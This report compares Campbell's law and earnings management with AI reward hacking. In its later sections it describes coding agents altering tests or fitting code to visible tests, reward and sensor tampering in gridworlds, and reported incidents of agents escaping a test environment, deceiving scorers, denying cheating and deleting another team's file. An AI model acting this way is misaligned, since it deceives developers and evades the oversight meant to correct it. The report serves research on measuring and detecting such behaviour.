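Part of the disagreement comes from using the same solved problems to measure two different things. For an AI company, a solution is excellent evidence of what its model can do. For mathematicians, a solution used to be evidence that somebody had understood something new. Because an AI can now produce a correct proof before any person understands it, a solution has become a less valid measure of understanding, even though nobody has falsified anything.

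The further claim, that mathematicians will understand less than they would have without the race, has much weaker support. The declaration gives no data on it, and its strongest warning is only that mass-produced results "could destroy fertile ground". Gowers offers one concrete example, although he doesn't present it as evidence of harm. His group in Cambridge had been studying how people find proofs so that computers could learn to do the same. Language models then learned to prove interesting theorems without the group's insights, which removed one of its main reasons for doing the research, though Gowers still thinks it is worthwhile. The models' ability removed that reason, and would have done so even if no company had cared about famous problems.

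A second measure is possible in principle. Researchers could wait a year or two after an AI solves a problem, count the specialists who can explain the proof and use its ideas elsewhere, and compare that number with the number for similar problems that people solved. They could also test whether doctoral students are getting better or worse at tackling unfamiliar questions. They would still have to separate the effects of the race from the effects of simply having capable AI.

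Until someone has such results, the medallists' warning is a plausible hypothesis. An increase in correct proofs can't refute it, since companies would produce them whether human understanding was growing or shrinking. The lack of data on harm is also weak support for the companies' position. Kelman and Friedman's failure to find damage in English hospitals was informative because they had measured what they expected the target to harm. Neither side in the mathematicians' dispute has yet offered a comparable measure of understanding.

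## How the three effects interact, in a simple model

A teacher who needs a higher class average can alter students' answer sheets, drill the test's question formats, teach more mathematics, or do some of each. If the district starts guarding the answer sheets, the teacher still needs the higher average, so whether the children gain depends on whether the teacher turns to more drilling or more teaching instead.

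### Two gaps and a loss

Write *G* for the state of the process, *H* for the honest reading and *M* for the reported value, all in the same units. Then

*M* − *G* = (*M* − *H*) + (*H* − *G*).

Suppose the district office receives an average of 29 out of 40. The pupils' own answers earned an average of 26, and they would have averaged 22 on a test of the whole course. The reported value is therefore 7 marks too high. False records add 3 of these marks (*M* − *H*). The other 4 are there because the honest reading also overstates what the pupils know (*H* − *G*), and this gap grows when an indicator loses validity without falsification.

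Process distortion is a fall in *G*, so neither gap measures it. If those pupils would have known 24 marks' worth without the pressure, they have lost 2 marks of learning. At another school with the same three figures, pupils might have known only 20 marks' worth without the pressure, in which case they have gained 2. The two gaps are the same at both schools, so they can't show whether the pressure harmed learning.

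### A worker who must report 12

The following example is this report's own and uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A worker must report *M* = 12 and can reach that figure through real work (*r*), coaching (*c*) and falsification (*f*). Coaching here means anything that raises the honest reading without improving the process.

*M* = *r* + *c* + *f*

*H* = *r* + *c*

*G* = *r* − *dc*

The number *d* is the harm that each unit of coaching does to the process, for example by taking time from untested topics, as in Holmström and Milgrom's argument. With no target the worker does none of the three, so *G* = 0 is the state of the process without any pressure. The worker's cost is

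½(*r*²/1 + *c*²/2 + *f*²/3).

Each activity gets harder the more of it the worker does, and falsification is the easiest. Six units would take 18 units of effort if the worker did only real work, 9 if only coaching, and 6 if only falsification.

In the cheapest mix, one more unit costs the same whichever way the worker produces it, since otherwise the worker could lower the total cost by switching. That means *r*/1 = *c*/2 = *f*/3. With a total of 12, the worker chooses *r* = 2, *c* = 4 and *f* = 6, at a cost of 12.

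If audits make falsification impossible, the worker has to make up the missing 6 units with real work and coaching, and chooses *r* = 4 and *c* = 8. This doubles real work, coaching and the total cost, which rises to 24. *G* falls from −1 to −2 if *d* = 0.75, but rises from 1 to 2 if *d* = 0.25.

When *d* = 0.75, the reported value is also further from the truth after the audits. They end the falsification, which cuts *M* − *H* from 6 to 0, but *H* − *G* rises from 7 to 14, so the total error grows from 13 to 14.

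For the general condition, replace the numbers 1, 2 and 3 in the cost formula with *a*, *b* and *k*, where a larger number means an easier activity. Without audits, the worker chooses *r* = *λa*, *c* = *λb* and *f* = *λk*, with *λ* = 12/(*a* + *b* + *k*). Audits raise *λ* to 12/(*a* + *b*). In both cases

*G* = *λ*(*a* − *db*),

so audits improve the process when *a* is greater than *db*, which means that real work is cheap relative to harmful coaching. Here the dividing line is *d* = 0.5. Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, draws a similar line with an angle between the proxy and the goal. Below 90 degrees, work aimed purely at the proxy still does the goal some good, and above 90 degrees it does harm.

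The condition implies that audits help only where the target was already doing more good than harm, and add to the damage where it was harming the process. This result depends on the cost formula. If the worker had already used up every easy way to coach, most of the extra effort after an audit would have to be real work.

It also depends on the worker continuing to pursue the target. Suppose that reaching 12 is worth 18 to the worker. Without audits the cost is 12, so the worker tries. With audits the cost is 24, so the worker gives up and *G* returns to 0. This reverses both earlier conclusions: audits now improve the outcome if *d* = 0.75, because the harmful coaching stops, but worsen it if *d* = 0.25, because the useful work stops too.

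Payment by the point gives a third result. A worker who earns 2 for every point reported, with no target, will again choose 2, 4 and 6, continuing each activity until another unit costs more than 2. If audits then rule out falsification, the worker has no reason to replace the lost points. *M* drops from 12 to 6, while *r*, *c* and *G* stay the same. The worker substitutes one activity for another only to reach a target.

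### Two ways to reach an earnings target

Researchers can test this using company accounts, because investors compare a company's profits, or earnings, with last year's figure and analysts' forecasts. A manager who is about to fall short has two main ways to close the gap.

One way to raise reported profit is to alter *accruals*, the entries that record income or costs in a different period from the one in which cash changes hands. Suppose a company has sold goods on credit and expects customers to leave $10 million unpaid. If it records an expected loss of only $6 million, its reported profit rises by $4 million but it has no more cash. The other way is to cut real spending. If the company cancels $4 million of advertising, its profit this year really is $4 million higher, but it may lose sales later.

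The published profit is *M*, the profit an unbiased accountant would calculate is *H*, and the company's long-term health is *G*. The lowered estimate resembles falsification in the model, though accounting rules allow some judgement and many such adjustments are legal. The cancelled advertising resembles harmful coaching.

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked finance executives what they would do if their company seemed likely to miss its target near the end of a quarter. The survey covered 401 companies, and about one in ten of those approached replied. About 80 per cent said their company might cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 per cent said it might delay a new project even if that sacrificed a little value. Far fewer said it might draw on reserves (28 per cent), postpone an accounting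 charge (21 per cent) or alter accounting assumptions (8 per cent).

One finance chief explained that auditors can question a company's accounting but cannot easily challenge ordinary business decisions, which fits the model well. The researchers handed out part of the survey in November 2003, soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. But Graham and colleagues acknowledge that executives may just be more willing to admit to cutting spending than to adjusting the accounts. The question also covered only actions that accounting rules permit, so the answers don't cover fraud. The researchers had no earlier survey for comparison, so they can't show that anyone had switched methods.

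Another question tested whether managers give up on a target they cannot reach. The executives considered a project that would return 16 per cent at a company whose capital cost 12 per cent. The project would lower this year's earnings by 10 cents a share, and analysts were forecasting $1.90. The average chance of going ahead was 80 per cent if the company would still earn $1.90 with the project, and 59 per cent if the project would push earnings down from $1.90 to $1.80.

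A company heading for $1.40 will miss the forecast anyway, so a manager who cared only about reaching it would have no reason to refuse the project. Yet the average chance of accepting it was lower still, at 52 per cent, which surprised the researchers. Executives apparently expected every further 10 cents to hurt, as in payment by the point, with an extra penalty for missing the forecast. They may also have thought that a company in that much trouble should avoid new projects.

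### Before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002 in response to the scandals. One provision made chief executives and finance chiefs certify their companies' accounts, which made manipulating accruals riskier. *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2007), a working paper published in a journal the next year, compared the two methods before and after the Act, using 87,217 annual observations of 8,157 companies from 1987 to 2005.

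Outsiders can't see which accruals a manager has manipulated. Cohen and colleagues therefore used data from other companies in the same industry and year to predict each company's normal accruals from its change in sales and its property and equipment. They treated the difference between actual and predicted accruals as the manager's choice. They did much the same for production costs and for discretionary spending, which includes advertising and research. Unusually high production costs can indicate manipulation because making more goods than needed spreads a factory's fixed costs over more units, which lowers the recorded cost of each one sold.

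After the Act, the unusual part of accruals was below its earlier trend by about 1.5 per cent of a company's assets. Unusual production costs were higher by 3.2 per cent of assets, and discretionary spending was lower by 1.1 per cent. Cohen and colleagues found that discretionary accruals fell from 7.3 to 5.2 per cent of assets at companies that had only just avoided a loss, which had an obvious motive to manipulate their earnings.

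The model predicts this pattern when falsification becomes harder, but the Act may not have caused it. Investors and auditors had become more watchful, and managers had seen the damage bad publicity could do. Accruals had also been exceptionally high during the scandals of 2000 and 2001, so some decline was likely anyway, as with Connecticut's traffic deaths after 1955. But a return to trend would not explain why real manipulation rose.

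Another result fits the theory poorly. On a combined index of real manipulation, companies that had just reached a target scored lower than other companies, both before and after the Act. The index is hard to interpret, though, because Cohen and colleagues added the separate measures together, so overproduction raises the total while a cut in advertising lowers it.

The underlying measures also have a weakness, since a company may cut advertising because customers have stopped buying rather than to manipulate earnings. Roychowdhury's *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, the source of these measures, considered this explanation and found that the evidence favoured manipulation. *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?* (Pincus, Wu and Hwang, 2020) re-examined the study by Cohen and colleagues and had mixed success in replicating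 its results. It supported many of the study's conclusions, but found that the trends depended partly on research design choices and that substitution was weaker after the Act than before.

### Adjusting the accounts after the year ends

Stronger evidence comes from the order in which managers act. They have to cut spending before the financial year ends, but can still adjust accruals afterwards. Zang (2012), in *Evidence on the Trade-Off between Real Activities Manipulation and Accrual-Based Earnings Management*, used this difference in timing to study how managers combine the two. According to a summary by her university, HKUST (2013), she examined companies that had only just reached or beaten a target, using 6,680 annual observations from 1987 to 2008. Managers used accruals less when real manipulation had raised earnings more than expected, and more when it had fallen short.

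Zang also found that companies chose whichever method had fewer drawbacks for them. They used real manipulation more when regulators were watching the accounts closely, or when they had already manipulated accruals in earlier years. They manipulated accruals more when they had poor financial health or a weak position in their industry, which made damage to the business harder to withstand.

Some of this pattern could come from how researchers chose the companies. If they select companies whose earnings landed just above a target, those with a large boost from one source will tend to have a small boost from the other, even if no manager planned it. Selection does not as easily explain why the mix also varied with the cost of each method.

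Li (2017), in *Is there a Trade-Off between Accrual-Based and Real Earnings Management?*, concluded the opposite, that the two methods are complements. The model allows both results. If the worker's target rises from 12 to 18, the worker's best mix becomes 3, 6 and 9, so coaching and falsification increase together. If audits get stricter while the target stays the same, coaching replaces falsification. A study that compares managers under different amounts of pressure may therefore find that the two methods rise together, even if stricter rules would make the same managers switch methods.

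The amount of real manipulation is also in doubt. In *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management*, Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek (2025) note that the accounting scholar Ray Ball has sharply criticised the belief that earnings management is rife. Ball asked how academics could detect distortions from published accounts when auditors with much better information apparently could not.

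Gerakos and colleagues used a different approach, based on what happens the following year. A company that understates its bad debts later records a larger accounting expense, whereas one that cancels advertising loses cash from sales. In annual data on suspect companies, they estimated that 35 per cent of earnings management came from real changes to operations and 65 per cent from accruals. In quarterly data they found only accrual management, perhaps because managers have little time to change operations in the last weeks of a quarter. This is hard to reconcile with the survey by Graham and colleagues, in which executives facing that deadline preferred to cut spending.

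It is reasonable to think that some managers switch methods when accounting rules tighten, since Zang's evidence on timing and the finance chief's explanation both suggest that they do. How much they switch is uncertain.

### Whether the switch made companies worse off

When a company shifts from manipulating accruals to cutting spending, it moves from something like falsification to something like harmful coaching, so its health could suffer. In a later article, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal concluded that companies trying to reach earnings targets destroyed more value than the high-profile frauds of the time. *The Economic Effects of Earnings Management Pre- and Post-SOX* reports that the increase in real manipulation after the Act lowered the value of companies, and investors were slow to notice.

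Terry, Whited and Zakolyukina (2022), in *Information versus Investment*, tried to measure the trade-off. They built a model of the economy in which managers can misreport earnings or distort investment, and fitted it to data on companies' investment and on accounts they later had to correct. When they made regulation in the model strict enough to stop misreporting, managers distorted investment more. Earnings became less informative, companies had to pay more for capital, and their average value fell by 5.7 per cent, but public welfare rose by 0.1 per cent. Whether the audits helped therefore depends partly on whether *G* is the companies' value to their owners or the welfare of everyone.

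The same model implied that the public would benefit from somewhat stricter regulation than actually existed, but that eliminating misreporting altogether would go too far. These results come from simulations of conditions nobody has observed, so the exact percentages matter less than the mechanism.

### Which remedy for which effect

The table shows how several remedies affect the worker who must report 12, assuming the reward is always large enough to keep the worker trying.

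| Remedy | Real work | Coaching | Falsification | Worker's cost | *G* if *d* = 0.75 | *G* if *d* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | −1 | 1 |
| Audits make falsification impossible | 4 | 8 | 0 | 24 | −2 | 2 |
| An unpredictable measure makes coaching useless | 3 | 0 | 9 | 18 | 3 | 3 |
| Both of these | 12 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 12 | 12 |
| A target of 6 in place of 12 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

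Audits remove false records, which helps anyone who needs the true figure, but they may do less to improve the work. *Efficient Manipulation in a Repeated Setting* (Demski, Frimor and Sappington, 2004) describes a theoretical case in which an organisation benefits from helping its employees manipulate the accounts. With that help, employees gain less from further manipulation of their own, so the organisation can spend less on motivating them to do real work.

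*Secret or randomised measures* are meant to reduce coaching. Manheim writes that an organisation can hide the measure, choose the weights of its parts after everyone has finished work, or draw the weights at random. In the model, an unpredictable measure improves the process whatever the value of *d*, but falsification rises from 6 to 9. A district that made its test harder to coach for without guarding the answer sheets might therefore get more cheating.

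Manheim also lists the drawbacks of such measures. Workers may think them unfair and get less useful feedback from them. Secrets leak, especially if the managers who keep them are judged by the same results. Random weights may reward something trivial more than something important. And if workers know the organisation's goals only through the measure, hiding it leaves them with nothing to aim at.

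*Several indicators*, which Campbell also recommended, can reduce both validity loss and process distortion if the new ones cover what the old ones missed. In Manheim's example, judging a school half on reading and half on arithmetic gives no weight to science, art and physical education. Even a rough measure of those subjects would reduce the incentive to drop them. But more tests offer no protection if teachers can cheat on all of them in the same way, and they take time away from lessons.

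Human judgement can be one of the indicators. For example, programmers who review each other's work will notice code that a colleague wrote quickly and badly to meet a target. Manheim warns that such reviews take up working time, and that people may respond by currying favour or, when they are competing for the same reward, undermining each other.

*Lower stakes* reduce all of the worker's responses. Halving the target halves coaching and falsification, but also real work, so it is a good remedy only where the target does harm. In Braganza's simulations of people competing on a proxy, effort was greatest when competition was moderate, which suggests a compromise. When Terry and colleagues simulated an economy in which managers had no incentive to manipulate earnings or investment, the average value of companies rose by 2.4 per cent, though they thought such an economy unlikely in practice.

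Manheim suggests rewarding people for reaching a standard instead of for scoring as high as possible. A salesperson who gets a fixed bonus for a certain number of sales has less reason to pester customers after earning it. But an earnings target is also a standard, and managers just short of one have a strong motive to manipulate earnings. A limit can also become a target. Manheim cites an observation that after regulators capped airline crews' working hours, airlines tried to keep their crews as close to the cap as possible.

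Stakes that start low may also rise. English schools give six-year-olds a short phonics check, which researchers had found useful for spotting children at risk of reading difficulties. According to Manheim, the check soon became a way of grading teachers and schools.

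## How AI researchers separate tampering from gaming

A *coding agent*, an AI model that can edit files and run programs by itself, has much the same options as the worker who had to report 12. Developers usually judge its work with tests, which run the code on sample inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Suppose the agent must write a function that gives the number of days in any month, and it can see three tests: February 2023 should give 28, February 2024 should give 29 and April 2025 should give 30.

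Suppose two agents are each asked to write a function that returns the number of days in a month, with tests for three months that have 28, 29 and 30 days. One agent can't get its code to work, so it alters the tests until they pass. The other writes a function that returns the correct numbers for those three months and 31 for everything else. Both report that all three tests pass, but neither has written a usable function. If the developer restores the original tests and runs them again, the first agent's code fails. The second agent's code still passes because its tests were already working properly. They didn't include June, for which the function wrongly returns 31.

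A coding model is *tampering* if it alters the tests and *gaming* if it fits its code to them. Gaming is also called *specification gaming*, which means satisfying the wording of a task without doing what its designer wanted. Researchers often call both tampering and gaming *reward hacking*. NIST, the US standards agency, uses that term for models that settle on unintended but highly rewarded solutions during training.

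Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave coding agents programming problems that left room both for tampering with the tests and for writing code fitted to them. To catch tampering, they checked whether an agent had edited the test files. To catch fitted code, they withheld up to ten tests per problem. They also had a language model read the agents' work. This was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little to it. Another drawback of hidden tests is that honest attempts containing mistakes can fail them too.

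The coding pair is easy to sort, but the main definitions disagree about harder cases.

### Conditions for trusting a reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines reward tampering as an agent's inappropriate influence on the reward process, and excludes gaming from that definition. Reinforcement learning is training by rewards. The reward process includes the program that calculates the reward, whatever supplies that program with information, and any means the user has of correcting it.

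"Inappropriate" is vague, so some AI researchers define inappropriate influence by the user's assumptions. A user trusts a reward only under certain conditions, such as the agent leaving the reward program alone. An agent tampers with the reward program when it influences the program in a way that makes one of those conditions fail.

Their example is a grid of squares on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks. At each step the agent receives

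reward = *p* × (diamonds in the goal area) + *q* × (rocks in the goal area).

The user intends *p* = 1 and *q* = −1, but the agent starts with the signs reversed, so it earns points for rocks. If it passes the square where the user stands, the user corrects both values. Each value also has its own square, which flips the value between −1 and 1 when the agent steps on it. The user can therefore trust the reward only if the agent neither avoids the user nor steps on the squares that control the values.

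With one diamond and two rocks in the grid, the agent could do any of the following.

| What the agent does | *p* | *q* | In the goal area | Reward received per step | Reward the user intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the user and delivers the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Walks around the user and delivers the rocks | −1 | 1 | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Walks around the user, flips *p* and delivers everything | 1 | 1 | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | −1 |

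An agent that only maximizes reward will flip *p* and deliver everything. An agent that walks around the user is also tampering, even though it changes neither value, because it prevents the correction the user was counting on.

An agent in the same grid could instead game the reward. If the user had offered a point each time a diamond entered the goal area, the agent could push one diamond in and out all day. Both conditions would hold and the program would count every entry correctly, but the user would have chosen a bad reward.

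Everitt and colleagues point out that nobody can identify tampering from the grid alone. Someone has to say which squares belong to the reward and what the user took for granted. A person who thought the grid was an ordinary puzzle would think an agent stepping on the special squares was playing well. Similarly, the coding agent isn't tampering when it edits old tests that a developer asked it to update.

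This makes the definition practical, since nobody has to know what the agent was trying to do. But the boundary then depends on how people describe their assumptions, which may be unstated. A user who vaguely assumed that the agent wouldn't exploit any loopholes could count almost all gaming as tampering.

The two are still worth separating because they need different remedies. Everitt and colleagues analyse one remedy for tampering, in which the agent judges its plans by its current reward function. The agent then gains nothing by flipping a value, because the change would not improve the planned outcome by that function. But if it foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, it will avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. A version that ignores future corrections when it plans has no reason to avoid the user, and it ends up collecting diamonds. Either version could still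 game the reward by pushing one diamond in and out. The researchers acknowledge that their remedies do not solve the problem of choosing a good reward.

### When the agent fools the sensor

In another version of the grid, the reward program uses a camera that shows only four squares near the agent, and the program counts the diamonds visible in the goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to the picture by visiting a certain square. Everitt and colleagues compare this to taping small pictures to the lens. The agent can earn the largest possible reward by covering the camera's view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

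They call this tampering with the reward function's input. Whether a change counts as tampering again depends on what the user expects. The picture also changes when the agent turns its head, but the user expects that. The agent tampers only if it changes the relation between the picture and the real diamonds by more than the user intended to allow.

They exclude gaming from reward tampering, but they also describe input tampering as "a specific variety of gaming", in which the agent fools a reward function with false information. The two statements can be reconciled if gaming refers to the program that counts diamonds and tampering refers to the reward process as a whole. The agent has gamed the program, which worked correctly, and has tampered with the process because the camera is part of it.

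Whether an act is tampering or gaming can therefore depend on what counts as part of the measure. The same paper mentions a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more "likes". If this is true, and the algorithm's task is to show people useful content, the researchers would call it tampering, because the users are the source of the reward. It would be just as natural to call it gaming, because the site counts every like correctly and the algorithm has changed the users' moods, which are part of the world outside the counter.

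Agents have since done something similar to the fake-diamond example without being given a special square. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, most of them told by the researchers involved. In one, an agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to feign success. This resembles gaming because the agent stayed within the game, but it also resembles input tampering because hallucinations make what the agent sees a less accurate picture of what is there.

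### The diamond in the vault

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, treat measurement tampering as a kind of specification gaming. An AI system tampers when it manipulates several measurements at once so that they all show a good outcome that hasn't happened. The researchers expected this mainly from models more capable than those available then, and they wanted to find ways to detect it before such models arrived.

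One of their four datasets consists of short computer programs about a vault that starts with a diamond in it. A robber and a protector each take a few actions. Three measurements then indicate whether the diamond is there: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". When all three are favourable, the researchers call the program a *real positive* if the diamond is there and a *fake positive* if it is gone.

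In 5,000 training programs the measurements were always right. In another 20,000 they could be wrong, and 10 per cent of these programs were fake positives. The task was to turn a language model that could predict the measurements into a detector of real diamonds, without labels showing which favourable results were fake. The researchers' techniques beat simple methods on most of the four datasets but did not reach the best possible performance.

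For simplicity, the researchers wrote the robber's and protector's possible actions by hand, and no AI system had tampered with anything. Researchers could therefore use the data to test whether a method detects tampering, but not whether a model would ever attempt it.

One of Roger and colleagues' fake positives combines two different acts. The robber takes the diamond and leaves a rock of the same hardness, while the protector changes the vault so that its measurements of shine and contents are false. Roger and colleagues count all three measurements as tampered with, but the hardness measurement is accurate, because the hardest thing in the vault is as hard as a diamond. The decoy rock would be gaming under a definition of tampering that requires interference with the measuring equipment. Everitt and colleagues would probably agree with Roger's group, since they regard a picture placed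 in front of a camera as input tampering even if the camera works perfectly.

Researchers can now take some of their examples from tests of real models. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 leading models on tasks with several natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, inferring the answer from information around the task, and tampering with functions used in the evaluation. A model could therefore tamper, take another shortcut, or do the work, all within the same set of tests.

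A more serious case occurred outside a planned study of cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 left the closed environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages in which they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. By contrast, for another of its datasets, Roger's group had to ask a language model to write stories about an AI that plans to deceive an auditor about its profits.

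### A cause that bypasses the goal

Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, who were later among Everitt's co-authors, proposed a clearer separation in 2019. They described tampering and gaming as two different types of Goodhart effect, using the classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. Write U* for the true goal and U for the proxy. In an ordinary case U* affects U, as when delivering a diamond raises the reward. They drew tampering as

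U* → U ← W

where W is something else that affects the proxy. The agent acts on W, so U rises and U* does not. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, W would be the values *p* and *q*. It could also be the feedback that people give a system during training, or the settings that determine what a camera shows. This is a *causal* Goodhart effect, because the agent uses a cause of the proxy that bypasses the goal.

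They placed gaming under *extremal* Goodhart effects, in which the proxy and the goal normally rise together but stop doing so when the agent pushes the proxy to its highest values. Their example is a boat-racing game in which an agent was supposed to follow the track and earned points for hitting blocks along the way. In ordinary racing, more points probably mean more progress along the track. The game counts every point correctly, but the agent gets the highest score by going in circles and hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

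The diagram separates the boat from the altered values, but it doesn't settle every case. The function that works for only three months also passes more tests without improving the program in general. One could label its list of stored answers W, and the diagram would then fit gaming as well.

Krakovna and Kumar had another criterion that deals with this better, which distinguishes what designers want, what they specify and what the computer runs. Gaming exploits a difference between what designers want and what they specify, while tampering exploits a difference between what they specify and what runs. The developer who wrote three tests specified a poor measure, and the fitted code exploits it. If an agent alters the tests, the measure the developer specified never runs.

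Software faults are hard to classify as tampering or gaming. Krakovna and Kumar count bugs that let an agent overwrite its reward as a cause of tampering, while Roger and colleagues describe agents that stumble on high-scoring glitches in games as a standard example of specification gaming. If a game mistakenly awards 100 points for a move, an agent that makes the move hasn't altered anything, but the program isn't the one the designer specified.

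### Sorting by where the exploit occurs

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats both tampering and gaming as reward hacking and sorts cases by what the model exploits.

At the *feature* level, a model exaggerates surface qualities that tend to earn high marks, such as length or flattery. At the *representation* level, it takes a shortcut that looks like real work, such as inventing a chain of reasoning or gaming a benchmark. At the *evaluator* level, it exploits the weaknesses of its judge, which may be a person or another AI model. At the *environment* level, it interferes with the tools, logs, tests or cameras around the task. The survey puts rewriting tests and reward tampering at this level.

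The levels run roughly from gaming to tampering, but the middle is unclear. A model that exploits an AI judge's known biases in its answer has submitted only text, as it was supposed to, but it has also made the judge less reliable. The environment level is also mixed. It includes camera-angle tricks that can make a robot appear to have done its task, even though the camera is recording accurately.

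Researchers use the term "reward tampering" loosely. Wang and colleagues list it among terms synonymous with or closely related to reward hacking, whereas Everitt and colleagues had defined it specifically to exclude gaming.

The definitions give these results for the same three acts. The survey doesn't mention code fitted to visible tests by name, but benchmark gaming is its closest category.

| Definition | Altering the tests | Fitting code to the visible tests | Adding fake diamonds to the camera's picture |
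|---|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues | Tampering | Gaming | Tampering, but also a variety of gaming |
| Roger and colleagues | Tampering, as a kind of gaming | Gaming | Tampering, as a kind of gaming |
| Krakovna and Kumar | Tampering (causal) | Gaming (extremal) | Tampering (causal) |
| Wang and colleagues | Environment-level hacking | Representation-level hacking | Environment-level hacking |

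The papers all classify altered tests separately from code fitted to the tests, at least as subtypes. They disagree over whether tampering is a kind of gaming or a separate category, so a figure for "gaming" may or may not include altered tests.

Dharna, Krakovna and colleagues instead separate gaming a training signal from breaking the intended constraints of the environment, though they describe their categories as somewhat overlapping. An agent that leaves its assigned workspace to look up an answer has broken a constraint without altering the scoring or tailoring its work to a gap in the test.

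### How often models cheat

Most measurements of cheating don't separate tampering from gaming. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) come closer than most in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, because they planted opportunities to cheat and recorded which ones a model used. They had 12 models play text-based games in series of three and counted the share of series in which a model cheated at least once.

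On average, models read a hidden file containing the solution in 12.7 per cent of series and exploited a bug planted in the game in 34.8 per cent. In two-player games, they read their opponent's private instructions in 17.5 per cent of series and tried to change what the opponent saw in 3.8 per cent. The four rates averaged 17.2 per cent.

These counts are separate, but they don't divide tampering from gaming. A model that reads a hidden answer doesn't change the scoring. The bug was the most commonly used opportunity, and the definitions disagree on whether using that kind of bug is tampering or gaming.

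The separate counts are still useful because a model that rarely cheated in one way might often cheat in another. OpenAI's o3 read hidden solutions in 29.1 per cent of series but never used either trick against an opponent. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, read its opponent's instructions in 60 per cent of series but edited what the opponent saw in only 5.7 per cent. Most of the five models tested on puzzles of varying difficulty cheated more as the puzzles got harder, as the worker who must report 12 does when real work gets harder. Developers have since released stronger models, so the individual rates are somewhat dated. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) extends the method from games to practical computing tasks.

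Tests on cybersecurity tasks have found a lot of cheating, but their headline figures count every kind together. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a larger study of 22 models on 23 tasks. On average, models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating, so 37.1 per cent of the passes involved cheating. The strictest instructions against cheating reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent.

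The 37.1 per cent is a share of successful attempts. An earlier government audit that Kouremetis cites found cheating in 0.3 per cent of logs from a cybersecurity benchmark, but those logs include failed attempts too, so the different denominators may explain part of the gap.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, mainly studied how cheating spreads between agents, but also measured how often it starts without an example to copy. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round. That figure combines all cheats meant to pass an automated check. The instruction may have encouraged code fitted to those tests in particular, and an agent that took it literally could offer the same defence as the Texarkana contractors.

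The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports further results from the same test.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
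| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Small differences near the top mean much less. The researchers ran each scenario about five times, or roughly 125 runs per model, so 0.8 per cent is about one run. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent.

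Gray Swan also counts tampering and gaming together. According to Faisal, the rate includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. This did free up the space, and nobody falsified the figure. Because the rate combines these faults, two models with a rate of 4.1 per cent might have quite different ones. A company worried about altered tests could protect the test files, but that would not stop an agent from deleting another team's file.

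Figures from everyday use are much less reliable, but they do have separate labels. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports from users whose AI agents misbehaved. A language model sorted the reports into categories, and one report can belong to several. The model labelled 45 reports (1.2 per cent) as test tampering, 87 (2.4 per cent) as metric spoofing (faked performance figures), and 217 (6.0 per cent) as reward hacking. The most common label was overeagerness, at 43.4 per cent.

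These percentages are shares of complaints, and nobody has verified the incidents. The percentages don't measure how often agents tamper with tests, because no one knows how many tasks went well or how many altered tests users never noticed. The labels also overlap. An altered test may be counted under reward hacking too, so subtracting one figure from the other would not give the amount of gaming.

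## Whether Campbell's pair matches the AI pair

A police officer who leaves unsolved burglaries out of the files does much the same thing as a coding agent that alters its tests. A Soviet nail factory with a tonnage target resembles an agent that fits its code to the visible tests. Campbell described both kinds of behaviour about four decades before AI researchers began to distinguish tampering from gaming.

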